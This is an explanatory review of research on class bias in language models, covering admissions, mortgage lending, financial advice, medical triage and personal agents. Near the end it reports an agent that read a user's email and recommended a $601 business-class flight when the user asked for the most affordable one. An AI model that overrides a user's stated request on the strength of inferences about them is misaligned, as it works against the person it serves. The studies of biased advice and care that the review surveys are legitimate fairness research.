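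The strongest evidence that the models treated richer applicants unfairly is in their explanations. In 46% of the explanations for applicants who were not first-generation students, the models counted that against them (calculated from the paper's figures). Llama rejected the richer of the two example applicants partly because a private school and educated parents might show "a level of privilege that is not aligned with Amherst's values". Giving one applicant credit for overcoming obstacles is different from marking another down for not having faced them, although the effect is the same when places are limited.

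The preference also did not follow hardship closely. At the most selective colleges, Qwen admitted 40% of top performers from the poorest fifth when given the exact acceptance rate, and 32%, 19%, 16% and 13% from the successively richer fifths. Applicants in the middle did almost as badly as the richest. For example, the child of two schoolteachers may be just above the income limit for a fee waiver and is not a first-generation student, so these models would treat that child much like a banker's child.

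Some allowance for hardship is easy to defend, but one that depends so heavily on two yes-or-no answers is not holistic review. Nghiem and colleagues similarly write that the models often apply such details too rigidly, and they warn against concluding either that models promote equity or that they discriminate against the affluent. Their data cannot show how large the allowance should be, because the applicants were invented. Answering that would require knowing how students with the same record but different backgrounds do at college.

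### Newer models and fuller applications

The four models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and all date from 2024. In the closest test of newer models, affluent students did better. For *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, answer questions as a school counsellor on scales from 1 to 4. In college counselling, when the models knew only a student's class label, they rated low-income students 0.42 points below an unlabelled student and affluent students 0.47 points above. In planning for life after graduation, the two groups differed by almost a full point.

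These results may not conflict with the admissions audit. A counsellor who asks about a student's likely future is asking for a prediction, and a model may have learned that poorer students less often go to university. An admissions question, by contrast, is about who should get a place. The amount of information also matters, and Nghiem and colleagues always gave their models grades. When Adamczyk and colleagues added average grades and attendance, the typical effect of a class label fell from 0.31 to 0.08 points. Models blamed working-class students more than unlabelled ones for a lack of effort when the description was only vaguely positive, but less when it included average grades.

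Among the newer models, Grok 4.1 Fast's ratings differed most by class, and GPT-5.2 showed the least bias overall. All six rated "first-generation" students slightly favourably on average, but the study treats the term as an immigrant background, so it may not mean the same thing as it does in the admissions audit. The task may also affect the results, since models that wrote scoring code in the FairCoder test favoured students with highly educated parents.

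Repeating the admissions audit on current models might also give a different result if the format changed. Nghiem and colleagues had models judge applicants one at a time, but a college has to choose among them. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes an earlier test on requests for charity, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or medical triage, but they varied only names. They also found that models nearly always recognise an obvious audit, and a short list of facts that includes a fee waiver may look like one.

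Nghiem and colleagues left out the essay that a real application includes. Arcuschin and colleagues included personal statements and reported no class effect in admissions, but their method would probably have missed one because it discards any factor that a model often cites as a reason. The models in the earlier audit cited first-generation status in most of their explanations. The Hechinger Report describes a Stanford study in which AI gave some groups of students more praise and less criticism for identical essays, depending on how the prompt described the writer.

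*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) estimated how much applicants used language models in real admissions essays and found that use rose most among lower-SES applicants in 2024, perhaps because they had less access to other help with writing. Heavier use was associated with a lower predicted chance of admission, and the drop was larger for lower-SES applicants even after the researchers controlled for academic credentials and stylistic features. This correlation doesn't show that using a model hurt anyone's chances, because the applicants who relied on one most may already have been weaker writers.

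Some programmes already use models to help review applications. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes one such programme, for undergraduate research, whose staff treat human review as essential. They advise removing names, contact details and institution names before a model reads an application. That would hide a famous school, but personal statements could still reveal a parent's job or a first-generation background.

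## Lending and money advice

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) audits language models using the nine standard reasons American mortgage lenders report for refusing a loan. Five concern the applicant's ability to pay: debt relative to income, employment history, credit history, collateral (the property that secures the loan) and cash in hand. The other four are unverifiable information, an incomplete application, denial of mortgage insurance, and "other".

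Neighbourhood, school, occupation and income from benefits can signal a borrower's class beyond what income, debts and credit score show. Suppose two people each earn $50,000 a year before tax, pay $500 a month towards debts and have the same credit score. Debt payments take 12% of their monthly income (500 ÷ 4,167), whether they live in a rich suburb or a poor one. Occupation can be relevant because seasonal work can make income unsteady, but a lender can check that from the employment history. Benefits can repay a loan as well as wages can if they are likely to continue, and US credit law bars lenders from discriminating against applicants because their income comes from public assistance.

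Kumar and colleagues say there are few ways to test for socioeconomic bias in decisions. The main lending audits vary race rather than socioeconomic status, but they are still useful here because some also vary the strength of the applicant's finances.

### Race and weak credit in mortgage decisions

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, pairing a race label (Black or white) with a credit score of 640 (fair), 715 (good) or 790 (very good). GPT-4 Turbo then recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The researchers wanted to test a general-purpose model in a strictly regulated setting, though they don't expect lenders to hand mortgage decisions to one.

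In one lending audit, a language model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all available by April 2024, recommended higher rates for Black applicants. The audit measures racial bias, not class bias, because income, debt and property value were the same in both versions of each application.

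The table uses credit scores to show what happens to applicants in a weaker financial position. It gives the effect of a score 61 points (one standard deviation) lower, calculated from the paper's regressions.

| Effect of a lower credit score | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | −1.9 points | −6.7 points |
| Interest rate | +0.63 points | +0.75 points |

A weak credit score hardly affected a white applicant's chance of approval but raised the interest rate by 0.63 percentage points, which costs about $130 a month on the average loan of $334,000. Credit history is a legitimate reason to charge more, so this isn't class bias. But a Black applicant with the same weak score would pay about $100 a month more than the white applicant, and the racial gap in approval rates would grow from 8.5 to 13.3 percentage points. The racial gaps were also wider for applicants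 with more debt or smaller deposits.

Bias may therefore do the most harm to people whose finances are already weak. One likely reason is that a model approves nearly all strong applicants, so bias can change the decision only in close cases. If class signals work the same way, an audit that tests them on applicants with excellent credit will miss much of their effect. The researchers did not vary income, so the experiment can't show whether class signals do work this way or how the model treats low earners.

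Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, found a similar pattern in interest rates with a much simpler prompt that gave only the applicant's race, sex and credit score. A small Mistral model offered Black men higher rates mainly when their scores were below 600. But at low scores it was also more confident about approving Black men than about approving white men, so the apparent direction of the bias depended on whether the model was asked about rates or approval.

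Bowen and colleagues also checked whether race gave the model useful information about risk. In a separate sample of approved loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. After accounting for credit risk, the model showed no racial gap in interest rates until the researchers disclosed the borrowers' race. An audit of class bias would benefit from the same check.

### Whether an instruction removes the bias

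When Bowen and colleagues added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question, the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. The first instruction also slightly weakened the effect of credit scores, which lenders may properly use. The extra interest that white applicants paid for a low score fell from 0.63 to 0.58 points.

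Agarwal and colleagues had less success with such instructions. They took 8,373 applications that real lenders had refused and paired each with two neighbourhoods, one with a large minority population and one mostly white. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics cut the average difference in refusals between the two from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the difference to 14.1. Reminding Qwen of the law increased its difference from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

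The instructions also made some explanations less useful. When told to comply with the law, all four models gave "other" as a reason more often for minority neighbourhoods, relative to white ones. An applicant can't dispute "other" the way they could dispute a claim about their debts. The models were small, and the researchers did not use the prompt formats the models were trained on, so the instructions might work better in practice. A lender would still need to test an instruction on its own model before relying on it.

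### Neighbourhood and education in loan applications

Agarwal and colleagues' audit tests the effect of a neighbourhood's racial make-up rather than its poverty, because the paired neighbourhoods had nearly the same income relative to their metropolitan area. Three of the four models refused applications from minority neighbourhoods more often. The largest difference was in Llama 3.1's decisions on Hispanic areas of New York (54.7% against 34.0%).

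The reasons for refusal are more relevant to class, because models attributed money problems to applicants based on where they lived. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited insufficient cash in 35.3% of refusals for Hispanic areas of New York and 18.0% for the matched white areas. It also cited credit history more often for some minority areas, although the prompts contained no credit information. The prompts also omitted savings, and these gaps probably made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. A test of class could use the same data but match areas by race and vary their income.

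Bowen and colleagues came closer to varying class when they replaced the race label with a city. Within each state, the model recommended interest rates 0.06 points higher in the city with the largest Black share of the population than in the city with the smallest, but approval rates did not clearly differ. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that such cities may also differ socioeconomically, so some of this small effect could be a response to class.

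Chupilkin (2026) tested the effect of education more directly in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asking 18 models to rate applications for a $10,000 loan on a scale from 0 to 100. Every applicant earned $50,000, had a credit score of 680 and had made no late payments in five years. The prompts varied the applicants' education, race, gender, age and citizenship.

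A degree raised the rating by 1.54 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.42), and 16 of the 18 models rated graduates higher. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants, the reverse of Bowen and colleagues' finding in older models, and women scored 0.53 points higher than men. White men without degrees had the lowest average rating, 2.94 points below Black women with degrees.

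The three separate effects add up to 3.01 points, almost exactly the whole gap, so they explain the low position of white men without degrees without the special prejudice that the title could suggest. About half of the gap comes from education. Black women also lost points for not having a degree.

The education penalty is small, and the models Chupilkin tested gave ratings instead of decisions. A difference of 1.5 points would matter only to applicants near a lender's cut-off. The models favored applicants with a degree, a class signal, even when the prompt included income, debts and payment record. The experiment does not establish that this preference is irrational, because a degree may also predict steadier earnings.

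No test of this kind seems to have varied occupation or benefit income. Both would be easy to add to Chupilkin's prompt by keeping the annual income at $50,000 and changing only the job, or by replacing part of the wages with a disability payment of the same size and duration. Arcuschin and colleagues tested loan, job, and college applications. Some factors affected the models' decisions without appearing in their reasoning, including English proficiency and the formality of the writing, both of which can signal class.

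### How much money a model assumes a user has

About half of American and British adults use language models for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). Unlike a loan application, a request for advice may leave out the user's finances, so the model has to ask about them or guess.

In 2024, Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko tested whether names affect the advice models give, using 42 kinds of prompt about named people. SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) reports that the models gave worse advice when the name was associated with women or racial minorities, and the worst advice when it was associated with Black women. Class may have contributed to these results, since names also signal class.

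For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) collected 31,734 GPT-4o answers to the same request for financial advice from invented Indian users. The prompts varied details such as gender, age, education, employment, caste and district, but did not state the users' finances. Mahajan also had the model estimate each user's wealth, monthly income and savings, both before and after the user followed the advice, and added the three figures together as "total resources".

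When the prompts did not mention caste or district, the model's average estimate of a user's resources was 60.1% higher for men than for comparable women (264,700 rupees against 165,400). A few very large estimates account for most of this difference, so it is a poor guide to the typical pair of users. The median estimate was 27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women, a gap of 8%. Another table in the same paper implies a gap of about 48% between the averages.

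Education and caste also changed the estimates. The table shows average total resources in thousands of rupees, calculated from the paper's figures. The education results come from prompts that didn't mention caste.

| Detail in the prompt | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| No education | 66 | 108 |
| High school | 157 | 221 |
| College | 258 | 356 |
| Doctorate | 418 | 561 |
| Education not stated | 101 | 150 |
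| General category | 197 | 280 |
| Other Backward Classes | 134 | 209 |
| Scheduled Castes | 107 | 174 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 108 | 173 |
| Caste not stated | 234 | 319 |

The caste labels are official Indian categories. The Scheduled Castes are groups once treated as untouchable, the Scheduled Tribes are indigenous communities, and the Other Backward Classes are other groups that the state recognises as disadvantaged. "General" covers everyone else. Caste is hereditary and differs from class, but it affects education, work and wealth, so a caste label also signals class.

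GPT-4o predicted that people from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes would have nearly 40% less money after receiving advice than people in the General category. It predicted that people who didn't state their caste would do at least as well as the General category, and that people who didn't state their education would fall between those with no education and high-school graduates. It therefore didn't consistently treat users who left out these details as either rich or poor.

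The model's estimates were also higher for more prosperous places. Across 777 districts, they rose with night-time brightness and the use of a payment app, and their state averages correlated at about 0.8 or more with economic output per person. A user's district alone was enough to change the model's estimate of how rich they were.

The gender gap in initial resources fell to 2.5% when prompts named the district, and Mahajan concludes that naming the district makes the model rely less on gender. The users' age could also explain the drop. The paper's breakdown of prompts lists the same age for all the district personas, and their average resources of about 23,000 rupees are close to those of 25-year-olds in the gender-only prompts. The gender gap grew with age in the rest of the data, so it would probably have been small among these young users even if the prompts hadn't named the district.

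### From a guess about wealth to different advice

An estimate can differ between groups without being unfair. Graduates tend to have more money than people who never went to school, and Mahajan had asked the model to guess. The guess matters when it changes the advice the user gets. A model may recommend a savings account and an emergency fund if it estimates that someone has 10,000 rupees, but shares if it estimates that the same person has 300,000.

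GPT-4o's advice differed by gender. In another language model's comparison of matched answers, those for men more often covered investing, networking and starting a business, while those for women more often covered cautious saving, community groups and basic financial literacy. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of 200 sampled judgements. However, a simple keyword count showed little difference in topics, so the advice differed mainly in emphasis. Mahajan did not report the same comparison for caste or education, and no experiment showed that the assumed wealth caused the differences. Giving every persona the same savings would test that directly.

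Following cautious investment advice for decades can cost a saver a lot of money. Saving $100 a month for 30 years produces about $58,000 at an annual return of 3%, and about $100,000 at 6%. But shares can lose money, so someone who may need their savings next month could be right to accept the lower return. Whether the cautious advice is good depends on the user's finances, so guessing them from a caste or postcode is risky.

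Similar guesses can lower a student's ambitions. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), models recommended less prestigious universities to users described as low-class, and the average reputation score of Mistral's suggestions fell by 41%. Cost is a sensible concern, but many prestigious universities offer scholarships to poorer students. Those students may never apply if the model leaves these universities out.

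### What real users ask

Choukhmane and colleagues, economists at MIT Sloan and Stanford, asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. Only 34% of the descriptions included a dollar amount. GPT-5.2 answered the requests, and the researchers simulated people who followed its advice every year from age 22, adjusting the prompts as their circumstances changed.

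The advice was mostly sound. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had under $10,000 in financial wealth, while nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. This suggests models could help people who can't afford an adviser, but only if those people follow the advice and can spare the money.

The study compared groups that may overlap with class, but it did not compare rich and poor users, and its sample had too few people on the lowest incomes. Requests from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to about 4% less wealth at age 60, and requests from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to about 6% less. The simulated people faced the same pay rises, job losses and market returns in each comparison, so the differences came from the requests and the model's answers to them.

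Choukhmane and colleagues separated the effect of what women write from the effect of a gender label by randomly adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. Together, a woman's request and a female label lowered the recommended share of diversified stocks by 1.50 percentage points, with 0.96 points coming from what women wrote and 0.54 from the label. Race labels had almost no effect.

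The same experiment with class labels would be valuable, because an ordinary counterfactual audit measures only the label's effect. Poorer users could receive worse advice if they ask shorter questions or don't know which details matter, even from a model that gives everyone the same answer to the same question.

### When fitting advice to a budget helps

Tailoring helps when the user has stated a limit and the advice respects it. In simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, the model recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower when a request mentioned financial hardship than when an otherwise similar request did not. The lower rate is reasonable for someone who needs the money for rent. If a model ignored the hardship and told everyone to invest 20% of their pay, poorer users would get bad advice even though everyone was treated equally.

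A language model can give poor financial advice even when it knows a user's finances. When simulated people lost their jobs and their incomes fell by about half, the model told them to cut spending by a similar proportion, even if they had ample savings. Under standard economic theory, they should draw on those savings to keep spending fairly steady. Adding income and savings figures to the request made little difference. With a more structured prompt that also asked for professional, long-term financial planning, the model recommended smaller cuts.

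A model should keep its spending recommendations within a user's stated budget, but it can still describe options outside that budget. Someone with $300 in savings may need an emergency fund before buying shares, but can still benefit from learning how shares work and when they might be worth buying. If the user hasn't stated a budget and it would change the answer, the model can ask for one or give advice for more than one level of savings. This matters more for agents that read a user's email and shop for them, since they may act on a guess about the budget before the user sees it.

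## Medical advice for rich and poor patients

Medical cases test for class bias more cleanly than loan applications do, because a patient's income rarely changes the correct diagnosis. But income can affect which treatments are practical for the patient, which makes some results hard to judge.

### Tests and scans in the emergency department

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published the best-known medical audit in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the team gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half the cases were real and half synthetic. The models had to decide how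 urgent each case was, which tests the patient needed, how to treat them, and whether they needed a mental health assessment.

The models more often recommended a CT or MRI scan for patients labelled high-income, and no further tests for those labelled low-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the differences appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses at once. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary for clinicians, describes high-income patients as "far more likely" to get advanced scans. But with this many answers even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so significance is little evidence of a large difference.

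An earlier, smaller version of the study, the preprint *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives some idea of the size of the effect. It used 500 cases written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 23 labels and an unlabelled control, and collected 432,000 answers. The question about tests had four options: none, basic tests such as blood work, basic imaging such as an X-ray, or advanced imaging such as a CT scan. Qwen-2-72B's recommendations for high-income patients were on average 0.220 steps above the control, which is equivalent to moving 22 patients in every 100 up one step, for example from an X-ray to a CT scan. For the smaller Qwen-2-7B, the figure was about 9 in 100.

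Across all nine models, less testing was recommended for low-income patients (p = 0.013). With 4,500 answers for each label, that p-value implies an average drop equivalent to moving at most about 8 in 100 patients down one step in testing. "More likely" therefore describes these preprint figures better than "far more likely".

Homelessness had a larger effect, and it led to more care. In the preprint, the models rated homeless patients' cases as more urgent, admitted them to hospital more readily and recommended mental health assessments more often. GPT-4o's score on the yes-or-no mental health question rose by 0.840, or 84 more recommendations per 100 patients. (The preprint reports this as a 73.3% increase, which makes sense only if "no" counts as 1 and "yes" as 2.) Averaged over the nine models, the rise was at most 32 per 100 patients. An audit that combined low-income and homeless patients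 into one "poor" group could have missed both effects.

Some of the rise may come from mentioning any personal detail. One case described a 40-year-old with vomiting and diarrhoea. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was described as unemployed or homeless, but also when the patient was described as heterosexual. Two physicians saw no clinical reason for an assessment in any version. Perhaps models treat any detail in a medical case as relevant. Comparing a low-income patient with a high-income patient avoids this problem, because both descriptions include a personal detail.

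### Why later studies point in different directions

Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, applied much the same method to 100 stomach and bowel cases and ten models. Compared again with unlabelled patients, low-income patients had 1.49 times the odds of a mental health referral (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.82), and unemployed patients had 1.48 times the odds. If the models referred 20% of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.49 would mean that they referred 27% of low-income ones. Part of the rise could come from mentioning money at all, since the unlabelled cases didn't mention it.

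Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, asked twelve models five yes-or-no questions about 100 synthetic emergency patients and collected about two million answers. The models recommended brain imaging for low-income patients 4.0 percentage points more often than for patients with no sociodemographic label (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 5.8). They recommended mental health referral for homeless patients 7.7 points less often (5.9 to 9.5).

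Omar and Eyal Klang co-wrote all three studies, and the designs are similar, so the reversal probably comes more from the cases or the models. Dizziness can be a sign of a stroke, and a model that links low income with untreated high blood pressure might recommend brain scans for poor patients more often. Anxiety is another common cause of dizziness. If models already refer many unlabelled dizzy patients for mental health care, adding the word "homeless" could lower the rate by more than it could in Omar's mixed cases. The models also changed. The preprint's models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have trained models, possibly too strongly, not to connect homelessness with mental illness. Nobody has tested the same models on both sets of cases, which would show whether the illness or the model matters more.

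Tessler and colleagues found that the differences were largest when the diagnosis was unclear and shrank when the case contained better clinical information. Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, in which GPT-4o played an insurance company's medical reviewer. The model had to choose whether to repair the tongue after cancer surgery with a flap of tissue from the forearm or a cheaper skin graft. It approved the flap for 44% of patients from five rich Californian ZIP codes and 36% of those from five poor ones.

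Income may not explain that gap. Approval in the poor areas ranged from 17% to 64%, and the two highest rates were for Los Angeles, where the model's explanations mentioned easier access to specialists. When the prompt stated high or low status directly, GPT-4o approved the flap slightly more often for low-status patients (about 42% against 39% on average), although the paper's abstract reports the opposite. When Wu and colleagues added the size and position of the wound and stated that the flap should work better, the model approved it for 98% to 100% of patients in every combination of race and status. This is weak evidence about harder cases because the prompt nearly stated the answer, but it suggests that models rely on social details when they have little other information.

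Chinese models showed a different pattern. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan diagnosed 19 teaching cases and planned their treatment. The study varied income, education, health insurance, sex and ethnicity independently. Every patient had either a high or a low income, so the comparison doesn't depend on an unlabelled control. Recommendations for advanced imaging did not differ by income. Changing the income altered how highly the models ranked the correct diagnosis in five of the 19 cases, but neither income group consistently did better.

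The models suggested sending low-income patients to a different hospital 0.8 percentage points more often, and uninsured patients 4.5 points more often. Most of the insurance effect came from Qwen. Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as possible refusals to treat people who might not pay. Wong cites research showing that American emergency departments also transfer uninsured patients more often. Advice to go elsewhere can therefore either help patients get treatment or turn them away, and auditors can't distinguish the two by counting referrals alone.

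The largest class difference in the Chinese study came from education. For one outpatient with symptoms of an anxiety or panic attack, Qwen included this diagnosis among its three most likely 98.3% of the time if the patient had only been to primary school, and 30.8% of the time if the patient had been to university. The less educated patient was much better served here, but a model that too readily attributes such a patient's symptoms to anxiety would do harm when the cause is physical.

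Whether a model gives poor patients worse care can also depend on how one measures quality. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for a heart patient who insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. Plans for low-income patients were about 10% less likely than those for high-income patients to cover changes to the patient's surroundings. But when two senior cardiology nurses rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5, they gave those for low-income patients 0.33 points more for completeness and 0.18 more for usability than those for middle-income patients. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model wrote shorter and more directive plans for poorer people, as a paternalistic doctor might. If so, a patient who wanted to know the reasons for the plan might like it less than the nurses did.

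### Seizures in a banker and an undocumented immigrant

The most alarming figures come from a very small study. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) wrote one case about diagnosing epilepsy and one about treating it, each with a high-status and a low-status version. In the first case, a 32-year-old has had three episodes of falling, shaking and losing consciousness, but has normal brain scans and recordings. The researchers counted an answer as correct if epilepsy was the main diagnosis. Six leading models of late 2025 were right 58% of the time about the high-status patient and 13% about the low-status one.

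The high-status patient was a male banker from Texas. The low-status patient was an undocumented woman from Mexico who smelled bad and wore dirty clothes. The two differed in sex, nationality, immigration status, hygiene and occupation, so the study can't show how much of the gap is due to class. Sex alone could account for some of it. Doctors diagnose functional seizures, which look like epilepsy but have a psychological cause, more often in women than men, and a model could have learned to do the same.

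The second case has a similar problem. A patient with epilepsy has had one major seizure in the past year despite taking medication, and the right answer is to change the treatment. The high-status version is a male investment banker with a gold watch, and the low-status version is an unemployed woman from Panama in tattered clothes. The models were right 63% of the time for the banker and 38% of the time for the woman. Both patients say they take their medicine as prescribed. If a model assumed the woman was not taking hers as prescribed, it would have a reason to leave her dose unchanged. That would be a prejudice about honesty more than about illness, but the study did not test for it.

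Bhansali and colleagues could test the effect of class much better by comparing a male banker with a male cleaner, both from Texas and in clean clothes.

### Telling a model to ignore irrelevant facts

Bhansali and colleagues also tested an instruction they call an inoculation. They asked the model to consider whether any irrelevant facts of the case could have been different, and to answer after removing them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the high-status patient, then for the low-status patient. Each percentage is based on ten answers.

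| Model | Diagnosis | Diagnosis, with instruction | Treatment | Treatment, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 0 | 80 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 70 / 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 0 |
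| Kimi K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
| All six | 58 / 13 | 68 / 42 | 63 / 38 | 67 / 58 |

On average, the instruction cut the gap from 45 to 27 points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment, but Gemini 3 Pro accounts for most of the reduction. Without Gemini, the gap falls only from 40 to 32 points for diagnosis and from 16 to 12 for treatment. Gemini and GPT-5.2 clearly improved in both cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became worse at diagnosing the low-status patient, and its treatment gap narrowed partly because it made more mistakes about the banker. Kimi K2 diagnosed both patients more accurately, but its gap grew from 40 to 50 points.

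A gap can also be small because a model does poorly for both patients. Grok's gap in diagnosis nearly closed because its accuracy on the banker fell from 60% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.5 had no gap at first because it never gave epilepsy as the main diagnosis for either patient. With ten answers per cell, some of the smaller changes are probably due to chance, but chance can't plausibly explain Gemini going from none right to all ten.

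The instruction leaves the model to work out which facts are irrelevant. Wong tried a more specific one, telling models to judge urgency independently of the patient's occupation, insurance and home, and to consider the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. With it, the spread in emergency referrals between differently described patients fell from 37 points to zero in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 50 to 17 in Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 13 to 7 in GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini's average gap between poor and rich ZIP codes fell from 11.4 to 5.8 points, but the gap widened for the San Francisco Bay Area pair. Asking for the worst plausible cause may have narrowed the differences simply by sending more patients of every kind to hospital, which is safe for these symptoms but would be wasteful for a mild cold.

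A model will sometimes withdraw a questionable recommendation when challenged. In the 2024 preprint, Omar and colleagues challenged GPT-4o on 40 mental health assessments that it had recommended only when the patient had a label. In 30 of these cases, the model cited the label to justify its advice, and it withdrew 20 of those recommendations. In the other ten, it cited other reasons and withdrew only four. These withdrawals don't prove that the model detected a bias, because a model may also back down when its answer is correct. Testing this would require challenging sound recommendations too and comparing the results. In a hospital, someone would first have to suspect a recommendation, which is difficult without seeing how the model treats an otherwise identical patient from another background.

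### When poverty is a medical fact

Some of these differences are reasonable. Poverty can affect both a patient's risk of illness and which treatment will work, and each effect justifies different changes to the advice.

Liu and colleagues describe low income as a recognised risk factor for diabetes, so a doctor might reasonably check a poor patient for it a little sooner. But any difference in advice should be roughly proportional to the difference in risk. Suppose that 10% of housed patients and 30% of homeless patients would benefit from a mental health assessment. A model that used housing sensibly would recommend an assessment about 20 percentage points more often for homeless patients. GPT-4o's increase of 84 points in the preprint would be far too large. Omar and colleagues similarly accept that depression is more common among homeless people but think the size of the effect points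 to stereotyping.

Practical circumstances matter more after diagnosis. Someone without a fridge will have trouble storing insulin, and someone paid by the hour may not be able to attend three appointments in a week. A plan that ignores these circumstances may fail, even if it looks fair. Human clinicians take them into account when they send patients home.

Wong's experiment comes closest to separating a model's assessment of the symptoms from its advice about where to seek care. Gemini sent 23% of patients who said they lived in one of the city's nicer postcodes to the emergency room, compared with 73% of those who said they were uninsured or lived in public housing. Yet its average rating of how serious the symptoms were stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10 for every group. Wong attributes the difference in advice to the model assuming that poorer patients had less access to other care.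 But an unnecessary emergency visit is expensive, and poorer patients are the least able to afford one.

Access to care is a weak justification for the income effect in Omar's published study. The task was to identify which tests a patient needed, and a low income doesn't make a scan less necessary. If the patient can't afford the scan, a doctor can recommend it and then discuss where to get it more cheaply, but if a model recommends no test, the patient won't know there is anything to discuss.

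*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) had a GPT-5 chat model make 30,618 choices between two patients for scarce places, such as an early specialist appointment or a home monitoring programme. The prompt stated that both patients had the same clinical need, outlook and expected benefit. A patient with a high-status job, such as an investment banker or surgeon, was 19.5 percentage points less likely to get the place than an otherwise equivalent hourly worker. Being a major donor to the hospital lowered a patient's chance by 18.0 points, whereas in real hospitals money and connections often get people seen sooner.

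Unemployed patients did 2.6 points worse than hourly workers, so the model did not simply favour the poorest patients. As in the hiring tests, the forced choice probably exaggerates the model's preferences, because it picked the patient listed first 76.6% of the time.

Whether the model treated the banker unfairly depends on one's view of medical ethics and on what was being allocated. The model was biased if only clinical need and benefit should count, but some preference for the hourly worker is defensible if the worst-off should have priority. The penalty for a high-status job was largest when the hospital's foundation was giving out financial help, where a banker's lack of need is a fair consideration. A penalty is harder to defend for a specialist appointment. Gandhi and Balas object mainly that the model made these trade-offs without stating them, so nobody could review them.

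When giving individual advice, a model could avoid much of the problem by keeping the medical answer separate from the practical one. It could tell every patient with Wong's symptoms that they need urgent assessment, and reassure anyone worried about the cost that the emergency department must treat them. A patient in the South Bronx would then get the help that Gemini's advice seems aimed at providing, and the model would no longer tell a patient on the Upper East Side to wait.

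## Personal agents that infer their user's wealth

A chatbot usually has access only to what its user types. A personal agent, which carries out tasks such as booking travel, may also have access to the user's email and calendar, and can often infer the user's wealth from them. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with that information. In one run, a user asked for the most affordable flight to Chicago. An agent with no information about the user recommended a $91 economy ticket. An agent with access to the user's data found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the $91 ticket was still available.

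### Thirty-two users called Alex

To find out whether this was typical, the researchers, from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, invented 32 users, all called Alex. The users vary in wealth, job, health, life events and neighbourhood. Each trait has two levels, and every combination occurs once, so the 16 wealthy users and the 16 poor users have the same mix of the other four traits. Each user has an inbox of ten emails, two for each trait. The subject lines are the same at both levels, and only the contents differ, as in these examples.

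| Trait | Email at the higher level | Email at the lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | Capital gains of $847,000 | Wages of $31,400 |
| Employment | Board meeting | Next week's shifts |
| Health | Renewal of a top-tier insurance plan | Medicaid eligibility check |
| Life events | Purchase of a second property | Help to avoid eviction |
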